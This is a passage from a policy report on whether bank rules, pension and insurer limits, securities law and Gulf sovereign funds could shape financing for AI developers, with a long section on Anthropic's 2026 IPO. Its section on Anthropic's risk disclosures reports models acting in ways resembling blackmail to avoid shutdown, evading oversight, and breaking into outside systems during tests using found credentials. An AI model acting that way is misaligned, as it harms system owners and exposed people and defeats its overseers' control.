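These studies covered many companies, each of which needed little money compared with a large AI project. When a bank turned down a $300 million loan, one or two funds could make the loan instead. The Oracle package was more than 100 times that size. If a private credit fund has $20 billion and limits loans that depend on any one company to 5% of that, it can lend up to $1 billion to an Oracle site. Replacing the whole package would take 38 such funds, and none of them could then lend to the next Oracle site without exceeding its limit.

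The same leakage rate can also affect large and small projects differently. If 1,000 companies lose small loans and a third of the money is replaced, perhaps 333 of them still get their loans. A $9 billion data center project that replaces only $3 billion may have to stop, or open one building instead of three. Replacing part of the money does not necessarily save the same part of the project, because a building without a roof or a grid connection provides little computing power.

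AI borrowers would also be easier to watch. Leveraged lending involved many companies, but a few tenants and guarantors stand behind much of the AI debt. A supervisor could give banks a list of these few companies and ask how much each bank had lent against their leases and guarantees, including through funds. This would reveal the kind of indirect lending that Kim and colleagues found.

The strongest AI borrowers can raise money from investors that most leveraged borrowers could not rely on. A company with debts of six times its earnings usually has a credit rating below investment grade, so many insurers and pension funds cannot buy much of its debt. Meta's guarantee made Hyperion's bonds safe enough for those investors, so a rule that affected only bank loans would have had little effect on that deal.

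Leakage would therefore probably be higher for a hyperscaler than for the companies in these studies, and well above a third. It would be lower for a neocloud, or for a landlord whose tenant has weak credit, as the banks' trouble selling the Oracle loans suggests. A neocloud with a contract from Meta would fall in between.

Hyperscalers account for most of the spending, so leakage would be easier for most of the money, even if it were harder for many individual borrowers. A rule that covered only banks might slow the weaker companies and leave the strongest with less competition for chips and power.

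The type of rule matters too. The 2013 guidance covered loans that banks arranged and then sold, and a higher capital requirement would barely affect such loans.

### Why the six-times marker would not fit

A regulator could not simply apply the old marker to AI. Suppose that one company borrows $8 billion to buy chips and another borrows $8 billion to construct a data center. The chip owner must repay $1.6 billion of the loan in the first year, plus 6% interest, and its lenders require income of 1.15 times those payments. The building costs $10 billion and earns 8% of its cost each year after expenses. Once both are operating, their debts relative to yearly income are

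- Chips: $8 billion ÷ (1.15 × $2.08 billion) = 3.3 times
- Building: $8 billion ÷ $0.8 billion = 10 times

The marker would flag the building but not the chips, although chips lose value much faster. Lenders accept more debt on a building because they expect it to earn rent for decades. The result would be the same if Microsoft were the tenant, because the marker doesn't depend on who pays the rent. During construction, the building would have no income, so the ratio would be meaningless.

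To limit AI computing, a regulator would do better to set a threshold based on project size or number of chips. But a bank supervisor would struggle to explain why a profitable data center becomes a danger to its lender when it reaches 500 megawatts.

Timing is another problem. Large banks did not respond clearly until after the November 2014 clarification, more than 19 months after the original guidance. Hyperscalers' cash capex has been growing at about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would multiply by

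1.70^(19.6 ÷ 12) = 2.4

over the same period. A regulator could avoid some of the delay by stating from the start how examiners would apply the guidance. Borrowers might respond faster too, because private credit is much larger than it was in 2013 and many AI companies already use it.

### Looser bank capital rules in 2026

US policy has since moved toward bringing loans back to banks. In March 2026 the three agencies proposed new capital rules, and the Federal Reserve also proposed reducing the surcharge on the largest banks. The table shows Federal Reserve staff estimates of the change in required common equity, the highest-quality form of bank capital, from the memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026).

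| Banks | March proposals alone | With proposed stress test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest and most international | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| Most others with over $100 billion of assets | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Smaller banks | −7.8% | −7.8% |

These are percentages of the existing requirement, not percentage points. A 4.8% cut would reduce a 10% requirement to 9.52%. With the same 12% return for shareholders and 4% for depositors as in the earlier example, the annual cost of funding a loan falls by

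0.48% × (12% − 4%) = 0.038 percentage points.

On $38 billion of data-center loans, that saves about $15 million a year, too little to determine whether a data center gets built. The saving on a particular loan could be larger, because the March proposals would raise requirements for the largest banks' trading while lowering them for traditional lending.

The extra room to lend may matter more than the price. A Federal Reserve official estimated that the March proposals would reduce required capital by $20 billion to $21 billion across all banks, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. At a 10% requirement, $20 billion of capital could support $200 billion of ordinary corporate loans. Banks could instead pay the money to their shareholders, and AI companies would get only part of any new lending.

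Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the proposals, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* gives a higher estimate of about $60 billion for the largest banks. That estimate includes the effect of loosening the leverage ratio, which sets the minimum capital a bank must hold against its total assets, regardless of how safe they are. The agencies finalized that change in November 2025, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize rule modifying enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025), and it took effect in April 2026.

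The March proposals were not yet final at the start of December. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman told Congress the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete them. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) puts the vote on December 10.

Looser bank rules could slightly increase a supervisor's future influence over AI lending. If banks win back data-center loans from private credit funds, more of this lending will be subject to exposure limits and bank examinations. But tightening the rules on those loans later would give borrowers a reason to return to the funds, which would probably still be available.

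The Federal Reserve's stress test also now takes longer to change banks' capital requirements. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve decided to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for public comment on its scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Suppose the test adds a collapse in AI demand, and a bank's projected losses rise from 3% to 5% of its risk-weighted assets. Averaging gives 4% in the first year, so only half of the increase counts toward the bank's capital requirement. The full increase counts in the second year if the Federal Reserve keeps the scenario after banks comment on it.

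## Venture funds and the regulated institutions behind them

When OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, it had not drawn any of the roughly $4.7 billion that a group of banks had agreed to lend it (OpenAI, 2026). Rules on bank lending have little direct effect on a developer that raises money by selling shares. But venture funds buy some of the shares sold privately, partly with money from pension funds and insurers.

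### How a venture fund gets its money

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies, and a growth fund buys shares in larger private ones. Limited partners supply nearly all the money, and a management firm chooses the investments.

Each partner promises a fixed amount, and the manager calls for parts of it as investments come up, usually over three to five years. A fund typically lasts about ten years, and partners can rarely withdraw before it sells its holdings. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 US Evergreen Fund Landscape* lists these capital calls and long lockups among the features that kept most individual investors out.

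A rule on limited partners therefore acts slowly. Suppose that every January a pension fund promises $100 million to a new venture fund, and that each fund calls $20 million a year for five years. The pension fund pays out $100 million in a normal year. If its state bans new promises, it still owes $80 million in the first year of the ban, then $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. The total is $200 million, or two normal years of investment. (The delay is shorter when a manager raises money for a single deal, because the partners then pay almost at once.)

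A stricter rule could bar the pension fund from paying for AI investments it has already promised to support. Many fund agreements excuse a partner from an investment that would be illegal for it, and often let the manager collect more from the other partners. If the pension fund owed 15% of a $100 million investment, the other partners would pay $100 million instead of $85 million. The developer would receive the same amount, but the venture fund would have less left for later deals.

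Forcing the pension fund to sell its existing stakes in venture funds would take even less from the developer, which received its money when a venture fund bought its shares. The pension fund would have to find other investors to buy the stakes, probably at a discount.

### The limited partners and their rules

The SEC publishes the best US data on who invests in private funds, but it does not report venture funds' investors separately. The shares below come from its *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025 and cover the funds of large private equity managers, which mostly buy established companies.

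| Limited partner | Share of net assets | Main rule on its investments | Could the rule limit AI holdings as it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local pension funds | 16.4% | State pension statutes | Only if the holdings are imprudent or break a specific state limit |
| Other pension funds, mainly private employers' | 6.7% | Federal pension law | Only if the holdings are imprudent |
| Insurers | 5.5% | State capital charges and investment limits; Solvency II in the EU | Partly, by making all private shares expensive to hold |
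| Endowments, foundations and other nonprofits | 5.1% | Mainly state prudence laws | Only if the holdings are imprudent |
| Sovereign wealth funds and other foreign official investors | 10.9% | Their own governments' rules | Depends on the government |
| Individuals | 6.9% | Few limits on wealthy investors | No |
| Banks | 1.0% | Volcker rule and capital requirements | Only slightly, because the Volcker rule exempts many venture funds |
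| Other private funds | 23.4% | Depends on their own investors | Unclear |
| Everyone else | 24.1% | Varies | Unclear |

Family offices, which each invest for one wealthy family, have no separate row and probably appear under individuals, other private funds or everyone else. Most do not have to register with the SEC as investment advisers.

The shares for venture funds could be quite different. An earlier edition of the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* lists net assets of only $374 billion for venture funds in mid-2024, compared with $6.7 trillion for private equity. Many venture firms are also missing from the data, because the SEC does not require exempt advisers to file the form it uses to collect it.

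Pension funds, insurers and banks account for 29.6% of the money in the table. Their true share is probably higher, because they also invest through other private funds. If the owners behind "other private funds" and the SEC's catch-all "other" category (20%) resemble the rest, the share rises to 52% (29.6 ÷ 56.6).

These institutions face rules about risk and prudence, almost none of which mention AI. Private employers' pension plans come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that trustees must invest prudently and only to provide benefits. They must also diversify, but ERISA has no general list of forbidden industries. State legislatures set the rules for state and local pension funds, which ERISA does not cover. Many states have ordered their funds to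 sell holdings linked to Iran or Sudan, and a legislature could pass a similar law about AI developers.

Capital requirements are the main obstacle for insurers. A US life insurer faces a basic capital charge of about 30% on private equity stakes, or $30 million on a $100 million holding, before adjustments for diversification. The standard formula in Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules, generally starts at 49% for unlisted shares, although some funds qualify for less. A share in Anthropic carries no higher charge than a share in a private restaurant chain. Regulators could raise the charge for AI shares if they had evidence that those shares were riskier.

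The Volcker rule, part of a 2010 US law, stops banks from owning most hedge funds and private equity funds. In 2020 regulators exempted venture funds that meet certain conditions. Other laws also allow banks to buy some shares directly.

### Who bought the shares in 2026

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a $380 billion valuation and $65 billion in May at a $965 billion valuation. OpenAI's March round valued it at $852 billion. The table sorts some of the investors the two companies named.

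| Type of investor | Anthropic, February | OpenAI, March | Anthropic, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated institutions and managers of mutual funds | JPMorgan Chase, Fidelity | University of California's investment office, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price | Capital Group, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price |
| Venture, growth and hedge funds | Coatue, Founders Fund, Menlo Ventures, Sequoia | Andreessen Horowitz, Coatue, Sequoia, Thrive Capital | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
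| Technology companies | Microsoft, Nvidia | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank | Amazon, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix |
| State-backed investors | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi), Qatar Investment Authority | MGX, Temasek | GIC, MGX, Temasek |

SEC rules already bar an ordinary mutual fund from buying more hard-to-sell assets if the purchase would bring its total holdings of them above 15% of its net assets. Private shares in a developer usually count toward that limit, but shares that trade on a stock exchange generally do not.

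Although OpenAI's $122 billion funding round had many investors, three companies promised 90% of the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. heise online's *Record Funding* attributes the remaining $12 billion to investment firms and wealthy individuals. The individuals invested more than $3 billion through banks, so all the funds and institutions together contributed no more than $9 billion, or 7% of the round. Even a complete ban on investment by pension funds, insurers and banks would have made little difference to the total.

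Anthropic relied much more on financial investors. Of the $65 billion it raised in May, $15 billion came from hyperscalers that had promised it earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026). Other investors supplied the remaining $50 billion. If all of that had come through funds with the same mix of investors as the private equity funds above, pension funds would have supplied about $12 billion, or $20 billion after adjusting for the owners the SEC cannot see. The real amount was probably smaller, because chipmakers and state-backed investors also contributed.

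Anthropic could probably have replaced that money. Quartz (2026) reported that demand was well above the amount Anthropic planned to raise, and that at least one institution willing to invest up to $5 billion was having trouble getting in. Losing some investors might still have lowered the price. At a $965 billion valuation, new investors received 6.7% of the company for their $65 billion. If they had valued the existing business at half as much, they would have received

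$65 billion ÷ ($450 billion + $65 billion) = 12.6%.

Anthropic's existing owners would have given up a larger share of the company, but Anthropic would have had just as much money to spend on computing.

Tracing one pension fund's money is harder. Washington State promised $400 million to Menlo's funds for AI and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Dakota's *Real Assets, Private Credit, and AI Rebound Lead Q3 2025 Institutional Allocations*. Menlo later invested in Anthropic's February round (Anthropic, 2026), but it may have used other partners' money or funds it had raised earlier. Even if all $400 million had gone into that round, it would have been 1.3% of the total.

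### When a supplier buys the shares

Amazon rents computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, Nvidia sells chips for both, and Google supplies chips and cloud services to Anthropic. All three suppliers have also bought shares in their customers. In early 2026 OpenAI announced partnerships with Amazon and Nvidia on the same day as their investments, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in record funding round*.

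Unlike a pension fund, a supplier that invests in a developer can earn some of the money back through sales to it. For example, if a chipmaker bought $10 billion of shares in a developer, and the developer spent it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker would get a $10 billion stake for a net $3 billion in cash, before tax. This advantage disappears if chips are so scarce that the chipmaker could have sold them to someone else for the full price.

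No investor rule like those in the table above applies to these purchases, because the suppliers are not investing pension contributions, insurance premiums or bank deposits. The suppliers' boards decide whether to make them. Competition authorities can review large share purchases, but they would have to show harm to competition, and a supplier's investment could help a developer compete with Google or Meta.

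A government might still affect some of this money indirectly. Amazon's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026, so Amazon would have found it harder to keep its $50 billion promise to OpenAI without access to the bond market. Nvidia is very profitable and would have been less exposed.

The conditions a supplier attaches to a promised investment can matter more than any rule on investors. The Information reported that Amazon was paying only $15 billion at first and that SoftBank would pay in three installments through October. The remaining $35 billion from Amazon depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Delaying an IPO could therefore delay this private investment, unless OpenAI reached the milestone first.

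### Making pension funds divest

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants federal policymakers to keep pension funds and other important institutions out of speculative securities linked to data centers. AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* offers three possible measures:

- Pension funds would have to sell securities whose collateral depends on data centers.
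- Pension trustees and other portfolio managers would face stricter legal duties.
- Institutions would have to report more about their exposure.

AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* aims to protect savers, not to slow AI. It argues that companies are building data centers far beyond demonstrated demand, with record debt and circular deals, and that a downturn could damage pensions and life insurance.

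Forced sales would cover securities like Hyperion's bonds if the data center serves as collateral. They would not cover Alphabet's ordinary bonds, which have no such collateral, or a venture fund's shares in Anthropic. Under a wider definition that covered all AI-linked investments, forced sales would leave a pension fund much less diversified. Benham and MacLellan, two pension consultants, estimate in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question* that about 48% of a broad US stock index has AI-linked exposure if the count includes companies that benefit from AI construction. They also find such exposure in bonds, private equity, real estate and infrastructure.

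The main objection is fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put the members' interests first. A trustee who sells a good investment to slow AI is using members' retirement savings for another purpose. On November 23, 2026, the Labor Department proposed making this duty more explicit for private employers' plans (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). The current rule lets a trustee choose between two financially indistinguishable investments based on other benefits. The proposal would remove that option and also apply the duty to shareholder votes.

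This objection is strong against trustees who act on their own but much weaker against Congress, which wrote ERISA and can change it. According to Groom Law Group's *DOL Unveils Comprehensive Safe Harbor for Alternative Investments*, trustees already may not choose illegal investments, such as those on the US sanctions list. If Congress banned data-center securities, trustees would have to comply. Members could still lose money. A fund that had to sell $200 million of notes quickly at a 5% discount would lose $10 million to the buyers, and the data center behind the notes would keep running. The ban would restrain AI only by making the next data center more expensive to finance.

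Trustees can also sell for financial reasons. Cumbo and McDougall report in *UK. Pensions dump US equities over AI fears* that British pension schemes managing more than £200 billion had moved money out of US shares or bought protection against a fall in prices. A trustee who thinks AI shares are overpriced can sell them without a new law, but might buy them back after a crash.

US policy is making it easier for retirement savings to enter private funds. On December 8, 2026, the Labor Department finalized a rule that gives employers legal protection when they add private equity, private credit and similar investments to 401(k) retirement plans, provided they consider six factors, including fees and how easily savers can withdraw their money. *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026) puts 401(k) assets at $10.8 trillion in mid-2026. If savers moved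 1% of that into private funds, it would be $108 billion, or 29% of the net assets that venture funds reported to the SEC in mid-2024. Only part of that money would go to venture funds, and a smaller part to AI developers.

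## Securities law and AI developers that sell shares to the public

Since November 19, 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq exchange, without going through a private fund. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, was the largest in history. It also put the company under federal disclosure rules that OpenAI, which is still private, mostly avoids.

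### What the SEC checks

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register a public share sale with the SEC. The registration statement, usually on Form S-1, contains the company's audited accounts, its main risks and the rights that come with the shares. Most of it forms the prospectus, the document that investors receive. Anthropic's registration went as follows:

1. In June 2026 Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft. SEC staff read such drafts and send questions, and the company revises until the staff have none left.
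2. On October 26 Anthropic published the filing. A company has to publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the sale to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
3. On November 18 the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share.
4. Trading began the next day, and the sale closed on November 20.

SEC staff look for missing or misleading information. They do not judge whether a business is safe, or even whether its shares are worth buying. Every prospectus must state on its cover that the SEC has not approved the securities. The SEC can halt a sale or stop trading, but only in certain circumstances.

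| Power | When the SEC can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal order | The filing is incomplete or inaccurate on its face | Keeps the registration from taking effect |
| Stop order | The filing has a false or misleading statement about something important to investors | Suspends the registration until the company corrects it |
| Trading suspension | The SEC decides that the public interest and investor protection require it | Stops trading for up to ten business days |
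| Revocation | The company has broken the securities laws, for example by not filing reports | Stops brokers from trading the shares |

A developer that discloses that its next model might cause a catastrophe gives the SEC less reason to issue a stop order than one that does not disclose the risk. The SEC's power to suspend trading has the broadest wording, but a suspension is short and does not take back money the company has already raised.

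The SEC has a little more discretion over when to declare a registration effective, because the law requires it to consider the public interest. A hostile SEC could withhold the declaration, but a registration takes effect automatically after 20 days unless the company agrees to wait, as companies normally do. If Anthropic had refused to wait, the SEC would have needed to find a false or missing statement to stop the sale.

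### What counts as material

A company has to disclose certain facts only if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% chance of an accident that made Anthropic worthless would mean an expected loss of $30 billion, which is plainly material.

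This test leaves out most of the harm to other people. Suppose a model causes $5 billion of damage to hospitals and the developer has to pay only $50 million of it, which is 0.003% of $1.5 trillion. Investors might care about the developer's reputation, but the other $4.95 billion matters to them only if it eventually costs the company money. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of their shares, whether an accident kills a thousand people or everyone.

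If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares in the IPO. If the truth came out and the price fell from $83 to $53, the most that buyers could claim would be

1.127 billion × ($83 − $53) = $33.8 billion.

Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but Anthropic itself could not. For statements outside the registration, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

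A listed company also publishes quarterly and annual reports, and it must report some events within four business days. Under a 2023 rule, those events include material cyberattacks on the company's own systems. If a developer's model broke into someone else's network, nothing on the list of reportable events would clearly require the developer to report it promptly.

### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In the section, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that models have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, including to avoid being shut down, and that they are getting better at evading oversight.

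Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

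Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

The financial warnings are more conventional. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. If Anthropic misses certain obligations, it could default on others and lose access to the chips.

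Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO filing plays down the danger of AI, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

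The SEC would have trouble requiring such a disclosure. It adopted climate disclosure rules in 2024, but states and companies sued, and a year later the SEC stopped defending the rules. Congress has more freedom to require disclosures. In 2010 it ordered companies to report whether their products contained minerals that financed war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although a court later struck down part of the requirement as compelled speech.

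### Shares with few votes

Buying Anthropic's shares gives the public almost no control over the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, uses the single Class T share it holds to elect a majority of the board.

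If every Class A holder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The public's votes could decide the result only if a majority of the founders could not agree, because the Class F vote would then follow the Class A vote. Even then, the founders could cast many of the Class A votes, since they own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.7 billion together, more than the IPO sold.

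凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that if Anthropic's trust appoints one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and send the decision to a staff vote.

Under this structure, shareholders can neither vote to slow Anthropic down if they fear a catastrophe nor replace directors who resist faster growth. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. According to 凤凰网, this status protects the board from investors who might sue over a costly safety decision. But Anthropic still needs customers and new money, and Mills expects public investors to press it to build better models than its competitors.

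### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, went public in June 2026. It initially raised $75 billion, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriters bought extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so investors who buy its shares cannot choose to fund only its AI business or to exclude it.

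OpenAI confirmed in June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft IPO filing (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described chief executive Sam Altman as holding out for a higher valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both reasons could be true, and neither involves an SEC objection.

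By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that in September the company had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but found less interest than it expected. The delay could hold up the rest of Amazon's promised investment.

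### Whether warnings make money more expensive

If investors took Anthropic's warnings seriously, they might pay less for its shares, and Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the sale that Anthropic's public benefit status might deter some buyers. PitchBook (2026) considered founder control an open question for investors.

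Yet AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on the first day, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Selling 1% of the company brought in about $15 billion, compared with $9.7 billion in the private round in May. Investors might have paid more for the same company without the risks, but the warnings clearly did not leave Anthropic short of money.

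Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the IPO and about $26 billion from a simultaneous private sale to suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). After fees, it kept about $117 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That would cover roughly 15% of its computing commitments.

A fall in the share price after a listing has a weaker effect, because investors are then trading with each other. The drop in Anthropic's shares to $88.91 on their second day took no money from the company. If the price fell by a quarter from $83 and Anthropic then wanted to raise another $50 billion, it would have to sell about 803 million shares instead of 602 million. The extra 201 million would be only about 1% of the company.

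The hyperscalers have kept to their plans through larger falls in their share prices. Alphabet and Amazon still plan to spend more in 2027, even after Alphabet's shares dropped 13% and Amazon's fell over its AI spending. The market can restrain a weaker company more, as Oracle's discounted share sale showed, but Oracle's investors were reacting mainly to debt and cash flow, not to the danger of AI models.

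### Shareholder lawsuits

Investors have already sued over AI. In June 2025 Apple shareholders alleged that the company had overstated how soon it could add advanced AI to its Siri assistant. In January 2026 buyers of $18 billion of Oracle bonds sued, alleging that Oracle had not told them how much more debt it would soon need for AI. Weeks after buying the bonds, they learned of the $38 billion loan package for the data centers in Texas and Wisconsin.

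Both suits concern bad news that investors did not expect. A developer can protect itself by disclosing a dangerous or expensive plan in advance, which is one reason risk sections are so long. It cannot safely describe a risk as hypothetical if the event has already happened. Google learned in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed users' personal data and did not tell the public for months. Its parent, Alphabet, agreed in 2024 to pay shareholders $350 million, about 0.02% of its value at the time.

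The SEC's own cases over false AI claims have involved much smaller companies. In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when human workers were making them.

All of these defendants allegedly overstated what their technology could do. The same law would cover a developer that told investors it had tested every model for dangerous abilities when it had not. A vaguer promise, such as to take safety seriously, would be hard to sue over because courts tend to treat such language as ordinary promotion. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to the people a model had harmed.

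Securities law may therefore be most useful for exposing incidents. The threat of liability gives a developer a strong reason to describe an incident accurately, and lawmakers, insurers and customers can all read that description. They have to decide how to respond, because the SEC cannot order a developer to stop testing or training a model.

### Ways around a public listing

A developer can avoid most of these duties by staying private. US law generally makes a large company file public reports once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, but a fund with thousands of investors can count as one shareholder, and employees who received their shares as pay usually do not count. A company can raise an unlimited amount from wealthy individuals and institutions without registering the sale. OpenAI's $122 billion private round in March was larger than Anthropic's $93.5 billion IPO, though some of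 OpenAI's money came with conditions. Laws against fraud still apply to private companies, as the Nate case shows, but the SEC does not review their disclosures in advance.

Listed companies can also sell shares privately. Anthropic did not register the shares it sold to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, and these sales brought in 22% of the money it raised in November. Some of that money replaced other funding. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

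A developer can also list in another country, as some Chinese developers have done in Hong Kong. An American developer would gain less from this, because it would still have to follow US rules when selling to American investors and might have to file US reports if it had enough shareholders.

Stricter disclosure rules would make staying private more attractive, but private investors may not always supply enough money. OpenAI's reduced funding round suggests that some of them won't invest more, at least at the price it wants. A delay at the SEC could therefore hurt OpenAI in 2027 more than it would have hurt Anthropic, which, according to Mowshowitz, already had $131 billion on hand before its IPO.

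## Sovereign wealth from the Gulf

Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has been seeking $50 billion or more from the Gulf's largest sovereign wealth funds since early 2026. These funds invest the savings of states that export oil and gas, and they already own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### What the Gulf funds own

Abu Dhabi, the richest member of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has the widest holdings. Its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and its AI company G42 founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX. Saudi Arabia invests through the Public Investment Fund (PIF) and HUMAIN, an AI company that PIF owns. Qatar invests through the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA).

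| Investor | Approximate size | Stakes in frontier developers | Other AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | $49 billion fund | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Aligned Data Centers, bought with partners for $40 billion |
| Mubadala | $385 billion | Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | Part-owner of MGX |
| G42 | Not public | None reported | Stargate UAE |
| PIF and HUMAIN | $925 billion | xAI | Saudi data centers, with a target of 6.6 gigawatts by 2034 |
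| QIA | $524 billion | Anthropic, xAI | $20 billion venture with the asset manager Brookfield |

The investors rarely disclose how much they paid for each stake. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX bought Anthropic shares in both of its 2026 private rounds and again in the IPO, and had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading. That gain was about 1.1% of Anthropic's market value, so MGX must own at least that much of the company. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, but the funds and institutions in that round together supplied no more than $9 billion.

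HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion round in early 2026, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). Its xAI shares became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged.

### Stargate UAE

G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster, is part of a site planned for 5 gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts were due to open by the end of 2026, and the first Nvidia chips arrived in May.

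Hancock puts the cost of the entire campus at around $30 billion, but that seems too low for 5 gigawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $8.2 billion for 200 megawatts in the US, including chips, the costs would be

- 1 gigawatt: 5 × $8.2 billion = $41 billion
- 5 gigawatts: 25 × $8.2 billion = $205 billion

The $30 billion probably covers only the 1-gigawatt cluster, and perhaps not all of its chips. The rest of the campus would cost several times as much, and nobody has publicly committed that money.

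### Sums announced and sums invested

President Trump took credit for more than $2 trillion of investment promises from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE during a visit in May 2025. The seven largest Gulf funds invested $70 billion in the US that year, according to *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026). That was more than double the 2024 amount, but at the 2025 pace the funds would need 29 years to invest $2 trillion. PIF's purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts accounted for $29 billion of the $70 billion.

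Worldwide, the seven funds invested $119 billion to $126 billion in 2025, depending on the count. Much less went to AI. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) reports that Mubadala put $12.9 billion into AI and digital technology, the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion and QIA $4 billion.

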